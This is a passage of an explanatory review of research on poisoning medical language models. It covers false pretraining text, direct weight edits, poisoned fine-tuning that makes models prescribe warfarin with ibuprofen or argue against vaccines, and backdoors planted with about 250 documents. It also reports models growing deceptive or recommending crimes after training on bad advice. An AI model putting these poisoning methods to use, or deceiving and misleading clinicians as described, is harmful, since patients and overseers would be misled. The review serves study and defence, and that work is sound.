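Testers can overlook real harm if they have no truthfully trained copy of the model for comparison. When Tian and Rizoiu showed the models five sample questions with answers before each test question, a model trained on a false claim about a capital city scored 72.1 percent, the same as the original model. Its truthfully trained counterpart scored 73.2 percent. The false training had lowered the score by 1.2 points, a clearly significant difference that a comparison with the original model would not have shown.

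The scoring method also affected the results. For the same pair of models, averaging accuracy over several answer orders put the one trained on false claims 0.5 points ahead, while averaging each option's log probabilities before choosing an answer put it 2.5 points behind. Alber and colleagues also averaged before choosing, and another reasonable method might have given them a somewhat different result.

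Differences between training runs can be even larger. Tian and Rizoiu trained three pairs of models on the capital, changing only the random seed between pairs. The falsely trained model scored 0.3 points lower than its truthfully trained counterpart in two pairs, but 10.4 points higher in the third, because the truthfully trained model had done unusually badly. The standard error formula above does not include this variation.

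### Direct answers and later decisions

More questions on the poisoned subject would help, but the model's answers might still not predict how it uses a fact. Tian and Rizoiu tested this with a guessing game in which a program picks one of eight cities based on the model's answers to seven yes-or-no questions.

After 500 false statements per country, the two smallest models would still have passed a direct test in 15 of 33 cases. But these 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the smallest model's choice moved from the true city to the planted one, and for 12 of 18 such games in the next smallest. Two truthfully trained models differed from each other in this way in only about three games at the smallest size and one or two at the next.

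In these cases, after truthful training, the smallest model rated the true capital about 100 million times as probable per token as the planted one. After false training, the ratio was about 1.2. The true capital still ranked first, so the model's answer to a direct question did not change, but the model had lost nearly all of its preference for the true capital.

The bushfire study shows another way a check can fail. After training on the false posts, 15 answers claimed that people had been arrested for arson, but only seven gave the false figure of 183. Others gave 13, 18 or 133. A search for 183 would have missed eight of the 15 answers.

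To find out which part of the posts taught the false story, Tian and Rizoiu wrote passages that varied the number and the wording separately. When the passages described arrests for arson, 58 percent of the models' answers asserted such arrests even with the correct number, 24, in the passages, and 67 percent did with 183. When the passages described charges over allegedly deliberate fires, none of the answers asserted arson arrests, but 42 percent repeated the number 183 if the passages contained it. The models had learned the number and the accusation separately. A medical question about the right dose of a drug could likewise miss a false belief about what the drug treats.

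Teaching a model the correct fact did not always fix the decisions that depended on it. In one experiment, false statements about capitals had replaced all the true ones in the training text. After further training on the truth, the models preferred the true capitals in 96 to 100 percent of direct comparisons, but the program found the right city in only 10.8 percent of games, slightly less often than by guessing. Clean models that received the same correction reached 88.4 percent. When the false statements had appeared alongside true ones, as they would on the web, accuracy in the game after correction was 82.7 percent.

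These experiments used very high doses of false text. In the main capital experiments on the two smallest models, documents with false statements made up between a fifth and a third of the training text, compared with at most one percent in Alber and colleagues' models. The experiments show that direct questions can miss a learned falsehood, but not how often this would happen at realistic doses.

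### Overwritten facts and a doubtful claim of stability

*Layer of Truth* appears to report the same pattern of false beliefs and normal scores. The experiment tested four models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on 52 general-knowledge facts. The false versions included statements that the capital of France is Marseille and that the square root of 49 is 8. When 10 percent of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer 5 to 9 percent of the time. At 50 percent, the rate was 27 to 33 percent, and at 90 percent or more it exceeded 55 percent.

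The models' benchmark scores fell, although the paper's abstract attributes the missed harm to targeted replacement of facts "without degrading overall performance". On HellaSwag, the model with 3 billion parameters fell from 52.9 percent to between 37 and 41 percent, depending on the share of false statements. The model with 7 billion fell from 57.9 percent to between 31 and 37 percent, not far above guessing.

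The falsehoods may not have caused this drop either. The researchers also trained the 3-billion model on unpoisoned text for just as long, and its HellaSwag score fell by 15 to 17 points by the later stages. They call this decline much milder than the one after poisoning, but the poisoned versions of the same model lost 12 to 16 points on average. The damage from poisoning also did not grow with the share of false statements, and was at least as great at 10 percent as at 100 percent. Both results suggest that the narrow, repetitive training caused the drop, as in Tian and Rizoiu's spleen experiment. The researchers ran no such control for the 7-billion model, which lost more.

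The scores that did stay stable are only weak evidence that poisoning was harmless. On HH-RLHF, a collection of paired replies in which people had marked the better one, the models scored between 48 and 49 percent both before and after poisoning. If the task was to pick the better reply, they did no better than chance even before poisoning, so their scores had little room to fall.

The models' free-text answers revealed problems that a multiple-choice score does not show directly. Early in training, a poisoned model asked to justify a false answer could explain, in fluent textbook style, that helium has the atomic number 4 because it has four protons. Later, another was asked to explain why Marseille is the capital of France and instead wrote a forum post asking for tips on where to stay. An evaluator who read these answers would notice both the false belief and the damage from the training.

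### Tests of free-text medical advice

Newer medical tests have models write advice and then grade it for harm. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) describes one such test, built from 100 cases based on questions that doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. Each case also has ten variants with altered details that should not change the advice. For every case, physicians rated possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, on a scale from 1 to 9. A model makes an error of commission if it recommends a harmful action and an error of omission if it leaves out an important one.

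Twenty recent language models and four clinical search tools made potentially severe errors in 2.9 to 24.6 percent of cases, depending on the system. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37 percent of cases. More than 80 percent of the severe errors were omissions.

Two other studies support the distinction between exam knowledge and safe advice. In *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine*, Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025) found that models ranked quite differently on MedQA and HealthBench, which requires written answers. The median score on MedQA was 86 percent, while the best model scored 42 percent on HealthBench. *Study Finds AI Still Falls Short on Safety* (UVA Research News, 2026) reports that 16 models did consistently better on medical knowledge than on MedGuard, a set of 1,000 questions on topics such as privacy, fairness and resistance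 to misleading prompts.

NOHARM would be more likely than MedQA to expose a poisoned model, but it could still miss one. Its 100 cases come from ten specialties, and a claim about a subject outside them might never come up. The main score also counts only recommendations that match a list of rated actions, which eight language models proposed and physicians then merged and checked. If a poisoned model advised fasting for Halden fever and fasting was not on the list, that advice would not count as an error of commission. The model would lose marks only if it also failed to mention antibiotics.

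The small number of cases is also a limitation. A model that fails on a case tends to fail on its variants as well, and Wu and colleagues report correlations of 0.5 to 0.85 between results for the same case. By a standard formula, the 1,100 items therefore carry about as much information as 120 to 180 unrelated cases. Two models that make severe errors in about 10 percent of cases would have to differ by six to eight percentage points to be distinguishable, again treating the runs as independent. An increase of 4.8 points, like the one in the vaccine experiment, could easily go unnoticed. Most severe errors are omissions, but false articles are most likely to add harmful recommendations, so it would help to count those separately.

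Automatic grading makes larger tests practical, but its quality depends on the task. Wu and colleagues' grading program matches each answer to the list of rated actions, and it agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a study in which language models instead gave each answer an overall harm score. Each judge was consistent with itself, but agreement between judges was close to zero. A consistently strict judge is still useful for comparing two models, because it is equally strict with both.

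Testers also cannot rely on doctors to notice bad advice as they use a system. *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial in which 190 of 225 physicians made at least one harmful decision with an AI that steered them wrongly. Only two reported suspecting systematic steering or manipulation.

A single score on any test cannot show that a model has been poisoned. Ordinary models differ by more than 20 points on NOHARM, so a poisoned model could score lower than its clean version and still score higher than most other models. The best comparison, which Alber and colleagues did not make, would be with an otherwise identical model trained on true articles instead of the false ones. Testers would need several training runs of each model, many questions on the suspected subject, and graders who did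 not know which model wrote each answer.

Researchers can afford to train a second version of a small model without the false documents and compare the two. For a commercial chatbot, only the developer could train that second version, and it would first have to know which documents were false. Comparing each new model with the previous one would be easier, but the two would differ in many other ways, and the older model might have learned from the same false pages.

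## Changing a finished medical model by editing or fine-tuning it

An attacker who cannot influence pretraining can alter a finished model instead. Meta and other developers publish the weights (parameters) of some of their models. Hospitals and researchers download these models, adapt them to medicine and often share the results, and anyone in this chain can alter a copy and pass it on. Three studies from 2024 and 2025 made such changes to medical models in the laboratory. Their attacks could change answers far more than a small amount of false text in the pretraining data did, but most of the attacks require access that the author of a web page does not have.

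### Rewriting one fact in one layer

In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (2024), Han, Nebelung and colleagues inserted single false facts into models by editing their weights directly. They used GPT-J, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Meditron, a medical version of Llama 2. All four came out between 2021 and 2024 and have six to eight billion parameters, so the results are not evidence about today's leading models.

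The editing method relies on a rough picture of how a model stores facts. A model processes text through a stack of layers, each containing a block with two matrices, or large tables of weights. The first matrix produces a list of numbers called a key, which reflects the subject of the text, such as insulin. The second turns the key into another list, called a value, which carries what the model has learned about the subject, such as that insulin treats high blood sugar. To find a layer that matters, researchers can garble the subject's name in a prompt, restore the model's internal activity one layer at a time, and see which restoration brings back the right answer. Meng and colleagues published this technique and the editing method in 2022.

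The edit itself takes three steps. The attacker runs the subject through the model and records its key, k. The attacker then searches for a value, v*, that makes the false ending ("low blood sugar") as probable as possible. Finally, the attacker changes the second matrix, W, so that it turns k into v*:

W(new) = W + (v* − Wk)uᵀ / (uᵀk), where u = C⁻¹k

C describes how keys vary. Multiplying the new matrix by k gives exactly v*. For another key, k′, the output changes by (v* − Wk) times uᵀk′/uᵀk, which is close to zero if k′ has little in common with k. An edit about insulin can therefore leave what the model has learned about asthma almost unchanged.

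Han and colleagues say that they manipulated 1.1 percent of the weights. That matches the size of the edited matrix in GPT-J, which holds about 67 million of the model's 6 billion weights. The attacker supplies much less information than that, because the formula adds the product of one column of 4,096 numbers and one row of 16,384 to the matrix, so about 20,000 numbers determine the whole change.

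The team tested 1,025 false facts on 928 biomedical topics. GPT-4o helped write the test prompts, and a doctor who inspected 50 entries found 47 consistent with the intended false statement. After the edits, the average probability of the correct ending fell and that of the false ending rose greatly, including for reworded prompts. The article's main text describes the success rate only as high, and the figures are in the supplement. The rate counts the individual tokens that match the false ending, so it does not directly measure how many answers would mislead a patient.

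The false facts also affected related answers. After an edit inserted the claim that nitroprusside, a drug for lowering blood pressure, treats high blood sugar, GPT-J repeated the claim in several other contexts. An edit inserting the claim that aspirin treats cancer made the model mention genes, cells and chemotherapy more often. Across the whole test set, the models' free text became more similar in meaning to the false statements, according to an automatic comparison. Such comparisons can score "aspirin treats cancer" and "aspirin does not treat cancer" as similar, so ratings by doctors would have been stronger evidence.

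To check for damage elsewhere, the team measured perplexity, the exponential of the average penalty a model receives when predicting ordinary text. Perplexity did not change, which suggests that the models' general language ability was intact, but one altered fact could hardly change an average over so much text. Prompts about unrelated facts are a more direct check. Editing did less damage on these prompts than fine-tuning the same kind of layer on the false statement.

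Han and colleagues also wrote 1,048 false statements related to questions from the US medical licensing exam and used them to alter Llama 3. The altered model answered 36.0 percent of the questions differently from the original. The damage could show up in exam results here because the questions matched the planted falsehoods. A changed answer is not always wrong, though, and a weak model may switch from one wrong option to another.

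Han and colleagues suggest comparing hashes to catch such edits. A hash is a short code computed from the weights, and changing even one weight almost certainly changes it. A hospital could detect a doctored copy of a well-known model by comparing its hash with the publisher's. This would not help if the publisher were the attacker, or if someone had fine-tuned the model for good reasons, which would also change the hash.

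### A breast cancer model that recommends the wrong drug

In *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks*, Das, Tariq and colleagues (2024) compared the same editing method with poisoned fine-tuning. They used BioGPT, a biomedical model from 2022 that follows the design of the older GPT-2. They attacked both the original model and a copy they had first fine-tuned on 65,000 de-identified notes about breast cancer patients at the Mayo Clinic.

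The aim was to make the model use a chosen term in its answer, for example by recommending mesna, a drug that protects the bladder during chemotherapy, to a patient who needs a painkiller such as Tylenol. Das and colleagues call these terms "trigger words", but they are mostly words in the model's answer. Unlike with a backdoor, anyone who asked the ordinary question could get the false answer.

For the fine-tuning attack, GPT-3.5 wrote fluent answers that included the chosen term, and the team trained BioGPT on them. With advice from an oncology expert, they prepared 44 test questions about treatments and side effects, then used synonyms to expand these to 1,936 question-and-answer pairs. The poisoned models used the chosen terms much more often than the clean ones. Asked about diarrhoea, for which the reference answer was loperamide, one model recommended mesna and credited it with "protecting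 the bladder lining and reducing the risk of diarrhea". However, the count includes every answer that contains the chosen term, and some of these may be harmless.

Das and colleagues conclude that standard measures hardly distinguish poisoned answers from clean ones, but their scores only partly support this. For the copy trained on Mayo Clinic notes, a measure of word overlap with the reference answers fell from 1.00 to 0.73 after poisoned fine-tuning and to 0.31 after editing. Perplexity improved from 38.7 to 22.1 after poisoned fine-tuning, perhaps because the model had learned to imitate GPT-3.5's smooth prose. Comparing the model's answers with correct ones could therefore expose an attack that a fluency test would miss.

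The two 2024 studies seem to disagree about which method works better. Han and colleagues found editing more effective, while Das and colleagues got better-written answers from fine-tuning. The results probably differ because Han and colleagues fine-tuned only one layer, using only the false statement, whereas Das and colleagues trained on complete answers to patients' questions.

### Poisoned answers about real hospital patients

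The largest of the three studies is *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, from the US National Library of Medicine and the University of Maryland. The researchers took 1,200 discharge notes from a public database of intensive care patients and had GPT-4 shorten them. They then generated a normal and a harmful answer to each of three questions about every patient. The harmful answers were arguments against a Covid-19 vaccine, prescriptions for ibuprofen together with the blood thinner warfarin (a pair that can cause serious bleeding), or orders for a long list of unnecessary scans. The researchers used data from 1,000 patients for fine-tuning and from the other 200 for testing.

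The table compares copies fine-tuned on the normal answers with copies fine-tuned on the harmful ones.

| Model | Recommends the vaccine | Prescribes the dangerous pair | Orders an MRI scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.5% → 20.4% | 0.5% → 60.2% | 45.5% → 97.0% |
| GPT-4 | 99.5% → 2.5% | 1.0% → 77.1% | 21.9% → 85.1% |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion) | 100% → 12.9% | 5.5% → 94.5% | 46.8% → 98.0% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 95.0% → 1.5% | 1.5% → 91.0% | 23.9% → 90.6% |

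The copies fine-tuned on normal answers are a better comparison than the untouched models, which differed widely. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4 recommended the vaccine to every patient and the largest Llama 2 to only 8 percent. Fine-tuning on a thousand normal answers raised Llama 2's figure to 87 percent. This fine-tuning evidently teaches a model how to answer one recurring question, and it works about as well with bad answers as with good ones. The poisoned models behaved similarly on a second set of patients, from published case reports. The team also got broadly similar results by adding hidden instructions to the prompt, without any training.

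When the researchers mixed harmful and normal answers, harm in all three tasks rose with the share of harmful answers. For CT scans and X-rays it levelled off at a share of around 75 percent, while for vaccines and ultrasound scans it kept rising. The GPT models were somewhat more resistant to the poisoning than the Llama 2 models. Larger size did not help much, since the curves for the 7-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 were similar.

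These shares are far larger than the 0.001 percent in Alber and colleagues' vaccine experiment, but they are shares of a far smaller total. A share of 100 percent here means 1,000 answers, about half the number of false articles in that experiment. Yet vaccine recommendations fell by 79 to 97 percentage points in the models in the table, a far larger change than those articles caused. The fine-tuning answers had the advantage of coming last, undiluted by other data, and in the same form as the test questions.

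Poisoned versions scored lower than clean ones on some benchmarks and higher on others. GPT-4o scored 67.7 percent on PubMedQA after training on normal prescriptions and 61.2 percent after training on dangerous ones. This drop is about three times its standard error, so the choice of questions probably does not explain it. But the clean versions for the three tasks ranged from 61.6 to 67.7 percent on PubMedQA, so changing the harmless training data moved the score almost as much as poisoning did. In the scan task, the poisoned version did slightly better than the clean one on all three medical benchmarks.

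The researchers found a trace of the poisoning in the weights. They had fine-tuned Llama 3.3 with LoRA, a common method that keeps the original weights fixed and trains a much smaller set of added ones. The largest added weights were bigger in a model whose training answers were half harmful than in a clean model, and bigger still in a model trained only on harmful answers. Larger weights may be needed to produce answers that were improbable before fine-tuning. If so, harmless but unusual material, such as one hospital's own rules, could leave the same trace. The researchers point out that someone with a single suspect model has no clean version to compare it with.

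Other defences had mixed success. Shrinking the largest added weights cut the success rate of the X-ray attack from 100 to 72 percent but did less for tasks in which the attack was stronger. Rewording the questions lowered the success rate by an average of 43 points for the poisoned GPT-4o and 17 points for Llama 3.3. When the poisoned training data also included reworded questions, rewording lowered the rate by only about 10 points for GPT-4o and not at all for Llama 3.3. The researchers also asked GPT-4 to tell clean answers from malicious ones and reported an accuracy below 1 percent. Guessing would be far more accurate, so the figure probably means that GPT-4 recognised almost none of the malicious answers.

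### What each attacker must control

An attacker can edit a fact in a model without a dataset and can choose exactly which fact to change. The attacker needs the model's weights and a way to get other people to use the altered copy. This works only on models with published weights, unless the attacker is an insider at the company that developed the model.

An attacker can fine-tune a model on poisoned data and distribute the result, as in the 2025 study, or slip bad examples into a dataset that someone else will use. With a commercial model such as GPT-4o, the first method means paying for the provider's fine-tuning service, and the poisoned version reaches only people who use a product built on it. Das and colleagues have the second method in mind when they say that an attacker would need no access to the weights. But they controlled the whole fine-tuning process in their experiment, so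 it does not show how well a few hidden examples would work in another developer's data.

An attacker who plants text in pretraining data has the least control, because the developer decides which text to keep and how to train the model. But a successful attack reaches everyone who uses the model or builds on it. A hospital can avoid many of the other attacks by getting its model from the original publisher and checking the copy, but it still has to trust any data it uses for fine-tuning.

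### From bad medical advice to bad advice on everything

Several studies since 2025 have found that fine-tuning a model on bad medical answers can also damage its behavior outside medicine. Models trained on such answers sometimes recommend crimes or express hostility towards people in response to questions unrelated to health. Researchers call this emergent misalignment and first saw it in a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned to write insecure code. The damage spreads much further than in Alber and colleagues' models, where TechSpot reported that it reached untargeted medical subjects.

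Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI produced the effect with wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). For each field, GPT-4o generated 6,000 questions and three sets of answers: correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong. An obviously wrong answer might tell a person never to see a doctor. The team fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4o on each set and asked each copy 44 questions, such as how to make money quickly. The copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Every set of wrong advice caused broad misbehaviour, and the correct sets did not. Subtle errors did slightly more harm than obvious ones, possibly because models trained on obvious errors gave more absurd answers, which the team counted as incoherent and replaced.

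Ten of the 44 questions were about health. A model trained on bad medical advice would be expected to give harmful answers to those, so its overall score somewhat overstates the spread to other subjects. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by removing test questions in the same field as the training data. It also checks whether the model has simply become less capable.

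Reported rates of misaligned answers vary widely. Wang and colleagues cite work by Turner and colleagues (2025) in which models with as few as 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40 percent of the time and stayed coherent 99 percent of the time. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), a model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers to 360 of 1,344 questions outside its training field, or 26.8 percent. The rate was 34.5 percent after training on bad financial advice and 27.3 percent after training on bad sports advice. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 4.48 percent for Olmo 3.1, an open model with 32 billion parameters, after training on bad medical advice. The effect occurs in several models, but these figures don't establish a typical rate because the models, questions and graders all differed.

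Bad medical data may also make a model less honest. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models under pressure contradict what they otherwise state as true, for example when a seller wants to hide a product's harmful ingredients. On one part of the test, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters had an honesty score of 55.1 after training on normal medical answers and 38.0 after training on wrong ones. On a second test, the deception rate was 22 percent after training on normal medical data and 34 percent after training on severely wrong data. The rate was 27 percent without either training, so part of the gap came from the normal data making the model more honest.

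### How much bad advice it takes

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on sets of 6,000 health answers, varying the share that were subtly wrong. The models began to misbehave when 25 percent of the answers were wrong. In a similar test with code, they began to misbehave when 75 percent of the examples were insecure. At 5 percent wrong health answers, the models scored zero for misbehaviour, but the team could already see a change in their internal activity.

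Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, produced the effect with far fewer examples. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, and it misbehaved in about 45 percent of answers. Training on a random 5 percent of the same data, about 300 examples, gave roughly the same rate, while 1 percent was too little. These smaller sets contained only bad advice. When Wang and colleagues mixed 300 bad answers with 5,700 good ones, they saw no misbehaviour. The good answers probably counteracted the bad ones, so the ratio of bad to good answers seems to matter at least as much as the number of bad ones.

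Removing the 20 percent of examples that contributed most, by Paulo and colleagues' estimate, lowered the rate to about 40 percent, while removing the 20 percent that contributed least raised it to almost 55 percent. A developer who deleted some bad examples but missed the most influential ones might therefore barely lower the rate or even raise it. The team worked with career, car and education advice, so these numbers may not hold for medicine.

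Hu and colleagues report an effect from much less false data. When they added wrong medical answers to an ordinary set of instructions, a share of 1 percent, or roughly 100 examples, reduced the honesty score of Qwen2.5 7B by a quarter and that of Llama 3.1 by only 8 percent. Scores on general benchmarks again did not consistently fall, even with larger shares of wrong answers.

The deception results are much weaker when the share of bad answers is small. Qwen2.5's deception rate rose from 18.9 percent with no bad answers to 22.8 percent with 2 percent bad answers. The published percentages fit a test of about 180 scenarios, so this is a rise from 34 deceptive answers to 41, which could easily be chance. Llama 3.1 showed no clear increase until the share of bad answers reached 30 percent, and at 50 percent its deception rate was almost the same as with no bad answers.

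Ordinary human mistakes may also differ in effect from errors a chatbot writes on request. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on people's wrong mathematics solutions, insecure code and flawed answers to general questions. After they excluded versions that produced too much incoherent text, the rest misbehaved less than 1 percent of the time. None of these datasets was specifically medical. Perhaps the errors of a model told to be wrong are consistent, while people's mistakes are more varied and mixed with good intentions.

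### Why the behaviour might spread

Wang and colleagues propose that the model learns to play a character. Pretraining exposes a model to many kinds of speakers, including malicious ones. Making the model slightly more like a malicious speaker makes all the errors in bad medical advice more likely, so fine-tuning on that advice could have this effect instead of teaching thousands of errors separately. The character then also affects the model's answers about money and politics.

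To test this, the team used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many features that each tend to respond to a recognisable kind of text. They compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning and looked for features that had become more active. One of these, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, responds most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Artificially increasing its activity made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and reducing it made the misaligned versions behave better, which is good evidence that the feature plays a part in the behaviour. This same feature had already become more active when only 5 percent of the health answers were wrong.

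Li and colleagues dispute the persona account. They measured how close each of 822 test questions was to the fine-tuning data inside the original model. The closer a question was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Models prompted to act evil, rather than fine-tuned, did not show this pattern consistently. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could predict how it would answer particular questions afterwards.

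The format of the training data also affects how much a model misbehaves. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as computer code with the same content, and reformatted two other datasets in similar ways. The rate of misbehaviour fell by an average of 52.5 percent. Models trained on conversational bad advice may misbehave more in part because the tests resemble their training, since most test questions ask for advice or an opinion.

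Li and colleagues found a direction in the activity of the medically trained Olmo model that was associated with misbehaviour. Removing it lowered the rate of misbehaviour from 4.48 to 1.30 percent, but removing the corresponding direction from a model trained on insecure code raised the rate to 15.28 percent. This counts against the idea that all misaligned models acquire the same evil persona, because the same internal change should then repair them all. A weaker version of the persona account could still be right, since different data might strengthen different characters, and a character might come out more readily when a question resembles the training data.

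Researchers also disagree about how easily developers can undo the change. Wang and colleagues nearly restored a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code by training it on about 120 examples of secure code. Correct health advice worked almost as well. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports a similarly quick recovery, but traces it largely to differences in the length of the training answers. When the lengths were equalised, the models could switch back and forth between good and bad behaviour as the training data changed.

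Domingues and colleagues say the cause is still contested, partly because each explanation is based on different models, data and tests. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured how far each model moved from its original behaviour towards the worst possible score. The average shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral 3 (14 billion parameters) to 0.001 for Qwen3.8 (27 billion), with no clear relation to model size. Ministral 3 also lost almost seven points on capability tests, which may explain part of its high score. The fine-tuning method could not alter some of the main components of Qwen3.8's unusual architecture, so its near-perfect result may not mean that it would resist other kinds of training.

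## How many false documents it takes, and whether they reach the training set

Alber and colleagues trained their largest poisoned model on about 105 billion tokens, while developers train commercial chatbots on trillions. If attackers must add false text in proportion to the clean text, poisoning takes more work as training sets grow. If a fixed number of documents is enough, poisoning becomes easier, because a larger training set draws on more places where an attacker can publish. Experiments support the fixed number for simple hidden triggers, but for false beliefs the evidence is thinner and mixed. In either case, the documents also have to get past the software that cleans web text before training.

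### A fixed share or a fixed number

Alber and colleagues assumed that poisoning a larger model would take the same share of its training data. Their lowest dose, 0.001 percent, took about 2,000 articles. For Llama 2, which Meta trained on 2 trillion tokens, that share is 20 million tokens, which they estimated would take 40,000 articles. By the same reasoning, a model trained on 20 trillion tokens would take 400,000.

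*Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) also measured attacks by their share of the training data. An attacker who controlled 0.1 percent of the data could make a model favour one entity over another or change what it stated as fact. These changes needed no trigger and lasted through the later training that turns the model into a chatbot. Some simpler attacks worked at 0.001 percent.

Neither experiment shows whether the number of false documents needed stays fixed or grows in proportion to the training set. Alber and colleagues tested their lowest dose at only one training-set size, where 0.001 percent was 2,000 articles, so their result fits both possibilities equally well. The figure of 40,000 is an extrapolation that assumes the number grows in proportion.

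### 250 documents for a simple backdoor

To separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the training data, researchers have to vary the amount of clean text while keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, did this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. The training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Each received 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions, and the team ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

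The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger. Each poisoned document opened with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text from The Pile, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. After training, the team had the models continue 300 passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of their output. Random tokens are very hard to predict, so gibberish has a high perplexity. The team counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

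With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 for every model size, and with 100 documents the attack failed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035 percent of the standard training set for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest. The share for the largest model was about a sixth of the lowest share that Alber and colleagues tested. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this gave it no visible protection. Models of different sizes also acquired the backdoor at about the same point in training, after a similar number of poisoned documents.

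A second backdoor made the model switch from English to German. To save computing time, the team resumed pretraining an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters, Pythia, from its halfway point, with 0.1 to 5 percent of the examples poisoned. Runs with very different shares of poisoned examples reached similar success once they had trained on the same number of them. The attack needed somewhat more examples when they were packed into a few batches, perhaps because the model then received fewer separate updates from them. The team also poisoned copies of Pythia from three points in its original training. The latest copy had trained on four times as much clean text as the earliest, but both learned the backdoor after about four batches.

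In fine-tuning, the number of poisoned examples needed also barely depended on the size of the dataset. GPT-3.5 learned the German backdoor from 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. A formula that Souly and colleagues fitted to these results implies that making the dataset a hundred times larger would raise the number of poisoned examples needed for an 80 percent success rate by only about a sixth.

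All of these results concern triggered behaviour. In its summary, Anthropic limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors", and the researchers leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more documents. Training GPT-3.5 on just 100 German questions with English answers cut the German backdoor's success rate to below 30 percent, and similar training brought it close to zero in Pythia. But a developer can do this only after working out what kind of behaviour to correct.

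### Why a trigger has no competition

The Halden fever example helps to explain why a fixed number might be enough for a backdoor and too little for a medical falsehood. Suppose that t passages in the training data give the right treatment and f passages give the false one. The probability of the false ending that best fits the data is

f / (f + t)

If a developer collects ten times as much web text, the number of ordinary passages on a medical topic also grows about tenfold, and an attacker needs ten times as many false passages to make up the same fraction of the text on that topic. This is the fixed-share account. The fixed-number account applies when the attacker invents a trigger that nobody else uses. No other text shows what normally follows the trigger, so the attacker's passages are all of the relevant text, however large the training set is. The attacker then needs only enough documents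 for the model to learn the pattern.

False medical claims fall between these two cases. Thousands of pages contradict the claim that a common vaccine is dangerous, but few contradict a false dose for a drug approved last month, so a claim about that drug is closer to a trigger. The fraction is only a rough guide, since models also respond to style and wording. Still, Krestnikov's mathematics experiments suggest that models do not reliably favour the truth over a consistent falsehood that appears equally often.

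One fine-tuning experiment seems to confirm that clean text counteracts poison when there is no trigger. In *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) trained models on answers that subtly made the models fond of, for example, Stalin or the United Kingdom. A set of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one of 4,000 and 6,000, and the team concluded that the percentage of poisoned examples matters rather than the number. A reader of their post offered the explanation above, that clean examples "push back" against a general change in attitude but contain nothing to counter a rare trigger.

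The comparison does not fully support the conclusion. Doubling the number of poisoned examples while keeping their percentage constant did not increase the effect, but 2,000 examples may already have had the full effect. A mixture of 2,000 poisoned and 8,000 clean examples would have been a better test. The experiments on bad advice in fine-tuning come closer to such a test. About 300 bad examples were enough for Paulo and colleagues when used alone, but not for Wang and colleagues when mixed with 5,700 good ones.

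### The share within one subject

If competing text matters, the poisoned share should be measured within the subject rather than across the whole training set. The Pile mentions each of the 60 concepts that Alber and colleagues studied about 230,000 times on average. If an attacker added 2,000 false articles of 600 tokens each about one concept, the articles would make up roughly 0.0004 percent of all the tokens. The table gives an estimate of their share within the subject, counting each false article as a single mention.

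| Subject | Genuine mentions | False articles as a share of all mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Average concept | 230,000 | 0.9% |
| Ten times rarer | 23,000 | 8% |
| A hundred times rarer | 2,300 | 47% |

For the average concept, the false articles' share of the material on that subject is about 2,000 times their share of all tokens. If the attacker added the same amount of text about a rare drug, the false articles would be almost as numerous as the genuine mentions. The estimate is crude and probably understates the false share, since many genuine mentions are only in passing.

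By the same arithmetic, the vaccine result is less surprising than it first appears, because the false articles were one token in 100,000 of the training data but a much larger share of the text about vaccines. Compared with the 70,000 to 110,000 genuine mentions of vaccines estimated earlier, the 2,000 false articles were 2 to 3 percent of the total. If each genuine mention comes with about 100 tokens on the subject, which is a guess, the false articles supplied about a tenth of the text about vaccines. In *Layer of Truth*, when a tenth of the statements about a fact were false, models gave the false answer 5 to 9 percent of the time. The 4.8-point rise in harmful completions in the vaccine experiment is similar in size, though the two experiments measured different things and the match may be a coincidence.

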